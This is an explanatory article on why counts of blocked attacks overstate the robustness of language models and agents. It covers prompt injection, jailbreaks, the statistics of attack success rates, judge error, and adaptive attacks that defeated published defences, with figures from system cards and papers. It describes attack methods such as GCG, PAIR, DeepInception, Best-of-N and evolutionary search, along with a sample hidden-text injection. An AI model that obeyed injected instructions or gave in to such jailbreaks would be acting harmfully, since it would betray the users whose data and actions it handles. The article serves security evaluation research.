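# Alternatives to Attack-Count Benchmarks for AI Robustness

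## What does it mean to say that an AI system withstood a number of attacks?

In AI security, robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep behaving as its developer and users intend while someone tries to make it do otherwise. Most of these systems run on large language models, which take in text, and often images, and reply with text. Some systems only converse, while others are agents that read web pages and email, run code and operate software on a user's behalf. Developers, and companies that sell protective software, test robustness by attacking these systems themselves or paying others to. They often publish the result as an attack count, which is the number of attack prompts tried, along with the share that succeeded or failed.

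For example, Anthropic publishes a document of test results, called a system card, with each of its Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios when a set of safeguards called auto mode was on. In the usual form, that is 129 tested and 100% blocked.

The 129 are scenarios rather than individual attacks, and in each one Claude works in a web browser and meets a hostile instruction that a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) devised. The attacker gets 10 attempts per scenario, so the result is zero successes in about 1,290 attempts in each of two settings, with and without the model's extended reasoning. Anthropic picked the scenarios so that the model always sees the hostile text, and a program inside each environment checks whether the attack worked.

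In auto mode, two safeguards protect Opus 5: probes, which scan incoming content for hidden instructions, and a classifier, which blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. With both removed and extended reasoning on, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios (8.5%). The result of zero successful attacks therefore applies to the model and safeguards together, within one product, Claude Cowork. Cowork users who leave auto mode off still have the probes, but Anthropic left the configuration with probes and no classifier out of the comparison.

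The source of the attacks is harder to determine. In July, Anthropic placed the browser test among its tests against attackers who refine their attempts in response to the model. In September, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it kept that description only for its coding and computer-use tests. It explained that the browser attacks came from testing Claude Opus 4.7 and that it had then applied them to later models. VentureBeat's comparison of developers' safety documents also lists a browser test with 129 environments in the May card for Opus 4.8. So the July result probably concerns attacks that people devised against an older model, not against Opus 5 with auto mode in front of it.

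### Who is attacking, and with what

The browser attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, that divert it from its user's request. In a harmless example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe on a web page. The page's owner has included a request, in white text on a white background, to praise a certain brand of flour, and the assistant ends its summary by praising the flour.

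In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. For example, if a developer forbids a chat model to swear, a user who gets it to swear by asking for a sailor's lines in a play has jailbroken it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly aim at content that could harm the public, while prompt injections tend to harm particular users, for example by sending out their private data or deleting their files.

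Either kind of test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge: the attacker can inspect the model's internal workings, see only the scores it assigns to possible outputs, or see only the finished reply. The attack budget is the limit on the attacker's resources, such as attempts, computing power, time or money. Budgets vary a lot even within one company. Anthropic's July browser test allowed 10 attempts per scenario and its coding test allowed 200, while an earlier Anthropic browser test, run on Opus 4.5 and other models, allowed 100 per environment.

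Anthropic describes the threat model behind its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and may try many times. Real attackers usually do not know the deployment they face, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable, but it applies better to an attacker with one target than to one with many. As Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and every agent that summarises one of them gives the attack another chance to succeed.

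### Rates and judges

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested attacks judged to have succeeded. The judge is the person, program or model that makes that decision. If a tester runs *n* attacks, and the judge gives each a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, then

ASR = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) / *n*.

A variant, ASR@k, counts a goal as reached if any of *k* attempts succeeds. Anthropic also reported results on a prompt injection benchmark of 1,130 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. Opus 5 had an ASR of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either 99.8% or 98% blocked from the same test.

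When a defence is said to have "blocked" a percentage of attacks, the denominator can also be unclear. To test a jailbreak defence called Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and ran them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Anthropic later described this as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got through, which is correct, since successes fell from about 8,600 to about 440. But the percentage depends on how weak the unprotected model was. If that model had already resisted 90% of the prompts, the same 440 successes would have meant that the classifiers blocked 56% of the 1,000 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

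The judge is another source of error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a company's policy. Some judges search the reply for certain strings, and others are language models with a grading prompt. The ASR comes out too low when a judge misses harmful replies and too high when it mistakes harmless ones for harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to catch the second kind of error. Even a perfect judge is of little use if the criterion is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

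### How a static benchmark works

A static benchmark tests a defence against a fixed set of attacks written before that defence was built. Gray Swan's benchmark began with public competitions in which people attacked leading models. The firm removed duplicate attacks and kept those that worked across several models.

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, is a standard benchmark for jailbreaks. It starts from 510 descriptions of behaviour that a model should refuse, of which 400 are text-only and 110 involve images. An attack method turns each description into one or more prompts, and the model under test answers them, up to a fixed length. The team trained a language model to judge whether each answer displays the behaviour. For copyrighted text, a program instead compares the answer with the original. HarmBench fixes the goals and the judge but leaves the attack method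 open. It becomes a static benchmark when testers reuse prompts generated earlier against other models. Nasr and colleagues report that evaluations of defences now commonly reuse known attack prompts in this way.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues also released in 2024, tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated settings: an office, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Each case has a user task, an injected task and programs that check the outcome. The user task might be to look up a meeting time, and the injected task, hidden in a calendar entry, might be to email a stranger. When the agent finishes, one program checks the simulated mailbox to see whether the email was sent, and another checks whether the user got the right answer. These programs are more dependable than most judges of jailbreaks because they don't have to interpret the agent's words.

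The original AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 injected tasks. Pairing every user task with every injected task in the same setting produces 629 cases. Testers commonly put all the injected tasks into one standard template, so "629 attacks" can be a single technique with 27 goals.

AgentDojo also measures clean utility, the share of ordinary tasks a defended system completes when there is no attack. A low ASR is hard to interpret without clean utility, because an agent that does nothing resists every injection. Anthropic's browser results don't include clean utility for auto mode.

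### How much of the input space a test can cover

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a realistic size, and consider only prompts exactly 20 tokens long, or roughly 15 English words. Each position can hold any of 10⁵ tokens, so the number of possible prompts is

(10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

A test that uses 10,000 of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts covers one part in 10⁹⁶. A test a million times larger would cover one part in 10⁹⁰.

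Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, 10⁵⁰ would remain after discarding the rest. Gibberish can also be harmful. GCG, a well-known automated attack, searches for strings, typically 20 tokens long, that need not make sense to a human reader.

Real prompts are also far longer than 20 tokens. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff puts the number of possible prompts to a model like GPT-5 at a one followed by a million zeroes, which is the number of 200,000-token prompts that a 100,000-token vocabulary allows. He runs prompt injection competitions and sells red-teaming services, so he has a stake in the argument, but the arithmetic does not depend on him. At the 1,000 prompts a second he assumes, trying all the 20-token prompts alone would take 10⁹⁷ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

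No attack count, then, covers a meaningful fraction of the possible inputs, but testing can still be useful. Pollsters learn a good deal about an electorate from a thousand people because of how they choose those people. Whether a test supports the tester's claim likewise depends on how the tester chose the attacks and on what the claim is.

### A record, a rate and a guarantee

People who say that an AI system withstood a number of attacks may mean that those attacks failed (a record of what happened), that attacks sampled the same way rarely succeed (a rate), or that no attack of that class can succeed (a guarantee).

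An accurate log and a reliable judge are enough to establish a record, but a rate requires more, as Chouldechova and colleagues explain with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The comparison is certainly true of those patients, but applying it to other patients is an inference that depends on how the people in the trial relate to those outside it. For attacks, the counterpart of the patient population is a distribution of attacks, which the threat model has to specify. Published tests are seldom close to a random sample of what real attackers would send. Anthropic calls its browser environments "curated", and Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked on several models. Gray Swan's selection probably makes its attacks harder than average in some respects, and it leaves out any attacks its contestants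 did not think of.

The Gray Swan benchmark also shows that a correctly measured ASR can later change a lot. Between July and September, the benchmark grew from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and the ASR of Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The tested system had also changed, because safety classifiers now passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8. But Anthropic found that this change did not make two of its other models less robust on the benchmark, so the different mix of attacks is the likelier cause. The July figure was correct for the July attacks, but anyone who had used it as the probability that a determined attacker succeeds would have had to more than double that estimate within two months.

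A guarantee covers every attack in a class, including those nobody has tried. One successful attack refutes it. Failed attacks can establish it only if the class is small enough for a tester to try every member and the system responds identically each time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that failed once may succeed when repeated. Testing can support a record or, with properly sampled attacks, a rate, but a guarantee for any class of realistic size requires a proof.

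Readers can easily mistake a result on a particular set of attacks for a claim about attacks in general. The Decoder reported a result for 129 scenarios under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article explained that the attack success rate was zero only with auto mode on. Anthropic was more careful when it published the earlier browser results for Opus 4.5, writing that a 1% attack success rate still represents meaningful risk and that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". That caution is warranted because Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, although most of the defences had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

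### Why developers go on counting

Evaluators use fixed sets of attack prompts largely because the alternatives take more compute or money. Running a fixed set takes about one query per prompt. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, an automated attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one 20-token string. Skilled human attackers often do better than such programs, but they are expensive and vary in ability.

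Fixed sets are also repeatable, so they are good for comparing versions of a system. When Anthropic tested its models in browser scenarios, without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, at least one attack succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. The figure was 71 for Claude Mythos 5, which is more capable than Opus 5 in several areas, and a developer would want to know that before release. Fixed sets become less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and it warns in its system cards that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security.

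Some developers publish less than this. In VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks against one type of connection to outside software, and Google gave no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x. Schulhoff hopes that the leading developers will drop static sets from their security reporting and use only adaptive attacks. He has a good case when the claims are made to the public, but static sets still help companies catch regressions internally. If an attack failed last month and works today, the latest change has probably broken something, and the engineers have an example to start from.

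## What can be concluded when few or none of the tested attacks succeed?

When every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may still be above zero, because a sample can miss a rare event. To work out how far above, assume that the tester drew *n* attacks independently from some population of attacks, and that an attack from this population succeeds with probability *p*. All *n* then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any *p* that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

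(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

If 1,000 attacks fail, the true rate may therefore be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 1,000 fail is the 5% in the equation. So a system reported as "1,000 attacks tested, 100% blocked" could still be one that an attacker would probably break with another 1,000 attempts.

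In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that a result of no successes did not hold when they repeated the requests. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, once each and without any jailbreak, and an automated judge counted no successes. When they collected 100 answers to each request, the same judge counted at least one success for 25 of the 50. From their own informal reading, they put the share of requests with at least one success at about 42%.

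Surgeons have long faced the same problem with new operations that have had no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged them to remember the 3/*n* rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the exact version of the rule for small trials and warned against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a trial found no adverse events.

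Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to AI testing from the laboratory of a security vendor, APIsec. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it leaves an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur also calculated how often a system with a given true success rate would pass a test without a single failure:

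| True success rate | 520 attacks | 2,100 attacks | 10,000 attacks | 100,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If none of 520 attacks succeeds, that is good evidence against a success rate of 1%. But a system with a rate of 0.1% would pass the same test more often than not, and one with a rate of 0.01% would pass almost every time. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, a tester needs 299 attacks to rule out a rate of 1% and 29,956 to rule out a rate of 0.01%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

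### When a few attacks succeed

For counts above zero, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If *k* of *n* attacks succeed, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* attacks out of *n*. The lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more successes would be equally unlikely. When *k* is zero the sum has one term, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the formula becomes the zero-success bound, except that a tester who needs no lower limit can put the whole 5% on the upper side.

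In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without its safeguards and in none with auto mode on. The first result gives an interval of about 4% to 15% for the true success rate, and the second gives an upper limit of between 2% and 3%. The ranges do not overlap, so the safeguards very probably helped against attacks of this kind. The ten attempts at each scenario are not independent, so counting all 1,290 attempts separately would give a misleadingly low upper limit of 0.23%.

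Kaur gives another example of why the unit matters. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Readers therefore can't estimate the share of responses that were bad, which matters more to users than the share of prompts that produced a bad response.

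### The tester's attacks and the attacker's

Both formulas apply only to the population of attacks that the tester sampled, and real attackers do not sample from it. They look for whatever works and reuse it. Suppose that a system resists every attack written in English but fails against every attack written in Welsh. A tester who runs a million English attacks will correctly report an upper limit of 0.0003% on their success rate, but an attacker who writes in Welsh will succeed every time. Kaur argues that a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless there is reason to think the two are related.

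Kaur also found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 queries from real users. However, those queries were mostly ordinary, and an attack benchmark should differ from ordinary use. The useful comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

A clean result is also little evidence of safety if the attacks would have failed against an unsafe system too. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a round of testing breaks an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. If the round fails, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). In Kaur's illustration, a failed round with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1 cuts the odds to a ninth of what they were. If *q*₀ is 0.85 instead, five independent failed rounds lower the odds less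 than that single one, because each round would break nearly any system, acceptable or not, and its failure is mostly luck.

To estimate *q*₁, a tester needs a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable. Developers often have one but, according to Kaur, almost never report how well the attacks worked against it. Anthropic's browser test is a partial exception, since Anthropic also reported how often the same scenarios succeeded against the older Opus 4.8.

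### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds for a goal drawn from the distribution of attackers' goals. This probability has a definite value only once the threat model specifies that distribution, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack.

They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would make little sense, however many patients were in the trials. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must accurately measure its underlying probability.

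Chouldechova and colleagues found a failure of coherence in a 2023 paper by Huang and others, which reported an attack success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for GCG on the same model. The new method kept the request unchanged and varied the model's sampling settings. It collected 392 answers per request and used a scoring program to choose the most promising one, while GCG got one answer. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

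To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The ASR for a single answer stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, which is enough when there are 49 tries.

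They then took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and submitted each one 50 times to the smaller Llama 2, without any jailbreak and at a very high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 methods scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a jailbreak's success can be attributed to its design only if it beats simply repeating the request.

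The same 160 requests also raise doubts about validity. Ten of them were meant to breach OpenAI's policy on political activities, and the original comparison reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten and found one that would clearly breach the policy if the model complied, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly permitted. A high success rate on such requests may only show that the models complied with requests the policy allows.

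### How far judges can be wrong

If a judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, then on average

measured ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the errors fall differently, one system gets an ASR of 46% and the other 60%.

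The zero-success bound is also weaker if the judge misses some successful attacks. If it recognises only half of them, recording no successes in 1,000 attacks gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the true success rate, instead of 0.3%.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran the largest check of automated judges against people, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 behaviours from HarmBench, and had people label 6,642 of the answers. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had already flagged all of these answers as successful attacks. The human labellers found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although their instructions counted partial compliance, and even advice that would not work, as harmful.

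Schwinn and colleagues next tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified only 45% of one model's answers to plain requests. The errors also changed how the attacks ranked. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful.

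The coin-flip result is less general than the title suggests. It concerns answers that one judge had already flagged, whereas most replies in a jailbreak test are refusals, which are easier to classify. The result still casts doubt on a high reported ASR, because an ASR counts flagged answers. When the reported ASR is zero, the dangerous errors are successful attacks that the judge missed. The study does not estimate how often this happens, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had classified as safe.

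Judges may also disagree because they apply different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A judge that looks for stock refusal phrases gave the attack an ASR of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. The team read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but also no useful help.

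Statistical corrections exist for a judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests, which in effect solves the equation above for *α*. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate a judge's two error rates and adjusts the pass mark accordingly. Suppose a developer wants to show that the true rate is below 1%, using a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The judge will flag 5% of the answers from a perfect system and 5.85% from one exactly at the limit. Because the developer has to tell those two figures apart, a small error in the estimated 5% false-flag rate would ruin the result. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy changes with the attack and the model, so a correction worked out on one system may not work on another.

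### Successes that do not repeat and rankings that reverse

Some recorded successes disappear when the judge evaluates them again. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attack methods on five open models and required the judge to return a harmful verdict ten times out of ten instead of once. The ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they examined. For PAIR, in which a second language model keeps refining the prompt, it fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which made it give the same verdict each time, so the inconsistency came from the judge.

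The order of the attacks stayed the same throughout, but the evidence is limited. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a set of ten prompts, so a different verdict on one prompt changes the figure by 10 percentage points. Their stricter rule is also better for comparing attacks than for deciding whether a system is safe, because an attacker needs to get a forbidden answer only once.

Models can also give different replies to the same prompt. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 ordinary prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero, a setting at which many people expect identical replies. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. A developer who reruns a fixed benchmark can therefore get a different attack success rate without changing anything.

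Rankings held up under repeated judging, but they can still reverse when the attack budget changes. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception scored 32% with one answer per request, and rewriting scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the team allowed DeepInception five answers per request and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

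With 50 requests, the Clopper-Pearson intervals for the last two figures are roughly 51% to 79% and 7% to 29%. A gap that wide is unlikely to come from the choice of requests alone. But Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment and claim no statistical significance. They also changed the number of searches along with the number of answers, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the answer limit alone.

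### Would better reporting be enough?

Testers could keep the ASR and report it properly. Most of the proposed changes take little extra work. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to write down the threat model and publish the judge's error rates for each system and attack. Nguyen and colleagues would compare attacks at equal budgets and give the unmodified request the same number of tries as a baseline. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that a single ASR is incomplete without the spread of results across an attack's many variants. Kaur offers a template that includes exact counts, the unit of counting and the upper confidence limit.

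In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. If developers followed these proposals, readers could tell whether one system really did better than another on a stated kind of attack, which they usually can't do now.

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the average success probability over a population of attacks, while a determined attacker looks for the single attack most likely to work. Suppose that one attack in a million always works and the others never do. A tester who samples 10,000 attacks will find nothing 99% of the time and will correctly report an upper limit of 0.03% on the average success rate. Yet anyone who discovers the working attack will succeed on every attempt and can share it with others. However many attacks are sampled, the results give only a lower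 limit on the success rate of the strongest possible attack, which is the rate of the best one found so far.

The average is still the right figure for some decisions. If most people attacking a chatbot paste in old jailbreaks from the internet, an ASR measured on a fair sample of those jailbreaks predicts how many will succeed next month. The average is the wrong figure when one success is enough to cause serious harm and the attacker can choose what to send. For failures too rare for a feasible test to detect, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark, state that clean results cannot certify the system, and name the other evidence they rely on.

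## Why do defences that pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt?

In a fixed test, the attacks exist before the defence does, so its designers can study them, and the attacks cannot change in reply. In practice, a developer releases a defended system, and attackers then look for something that gets past it. If the developer changes the defence, attackers can respond again. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the term more strictly, as an attack that is constructed after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of the defence, and is limited only by the threat model.

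Because the attacker chooses last, robustness is a minimum over attacks and not an average. Let *A* be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let ASR(*a*) be the attack success rate of attack *a* against the finished defence. Then

robustness = min over *a* in *A* of (1 − ASR(*a*)).

Suppose a test contains ten attacks. Eight never work, one works in half of the scenarios, and one works in the other half. The average attack success rate (ASR) is 10% and the strongest single attack has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who can pick a different attack for each scenario succeeds every time. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend running many attacks on each input and counting only the best result for that input.

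### Broken defences for image classifiers

Researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Attackers usually find the alteration by computing a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and following it step by step. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as able to resist attackers who could inspect the classifier. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to attackers. The classifier still made the same mistakes, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. With new ways of estimating the gradient, the team broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

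One of the six defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which covered a small set of the random choices. They called an attack over a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack over the whole distribution of random choices, and accuracy fell to zero. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The better of the two classified only 47% of images correctly under attack.

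The share of new defences that designers tested adaptively then rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They picked 13 defences from leading conferences to represent a range of ideas, and circumvented them all. Most added no robustness over a baseline model.

The designers' own adaptive tests had missed this, often because the designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had warned that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how testers apply them. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

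*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence for images yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training is still effective, but it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of alteration that were left out of the training.

### From images to language models

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the same problem in agents. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known prompt injections much better than its predecessor. The institute and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the newer model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, and tested them on held-out tasks. The ASR was 11% for the strongest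 existing attack and 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know the target's exact environment. Repeated attempts raised the average ASR on five injected tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues extended the argument to 12 published defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, for example to mark which text to trust. Three train the model on known attacks, four filter its inputs or outputs, and two run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

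The team attacked the defences using gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and learns from the ones that score well. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. All four methods propose attacks, score them, keep the best and try again.

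Most of the defences' designers had reported success rates near zero, and Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of them. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attack, and evolutionary search raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request the team tried. The results for the external defences on two models, using 80 AgentDojo cases, show how little the fixed attack had revealed:

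| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
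| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(The Protect AI figures leave out some injected tasks that its filter makes impossible.)

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a vendor could have added any of the seven defences to that model and truthfully reported that no attacks got through. PIGuard, a filter trained to detect prompt injections, did best against search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

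MELON is one of the two defences with a hidden check. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, search achieved an attack success rate of 76% without information about the check and 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping the check secret helped somewhat, but most attacks still succeeded.

In 29 scenarios that both the search and human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, and the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets a single run of the search against as many as several hundred people. Of the three contestants who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

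The competition results also show that a defence can have a low average attack success rate and still be broken. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.7% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.3% with it. The contestants still broke the defended scenario, although a vendor could describe the change as an 89% reduction in successful attacks.

Another competition, run by Gray Swan, had a similar outcome. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A fixed set of attacks collected from weak models therefore probably understates what attackers can do to strong ones.

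### How little an attacker needs

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker, which is not told what defence is in use and receives only the number of times each injection succeeded. A language model takes a ranking of earlier injections, generates a possible explanation for why some did better, and writes a new injection. The attacker has six rounds, and the same injection has to work across several user requests.

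The team ran this attacker against ten defences on five smaller models. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had blocked AgentDojo's fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. With DataFilter, another filter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The increases were smaller on models that were already harder to attack. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases and the adaptive one in 1.8%, so nearly any defence would have looked good on that model.

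Several system-level defences, which restrict what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise hostile text, remained effective against adaptive attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 0% of the time against CaMeL, 4.4% against ROPE and 7.7% against Progent. A fourth defence, DRIFT, relies partly on a language model's judgement while the agent runs, and the attack success rate against it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

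CaMeL's protection cut clean utility from 66.7% to 26.3%, while Progent and ROPE kept it at about 60%. But on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, both tested models completed fewer than 7% of tasks with Progent. ROPE has the best balance of protection and utility of the four in these results. However, four of the six people behind AutoDojo also designed ROPE, so an outside test would be more convincing.

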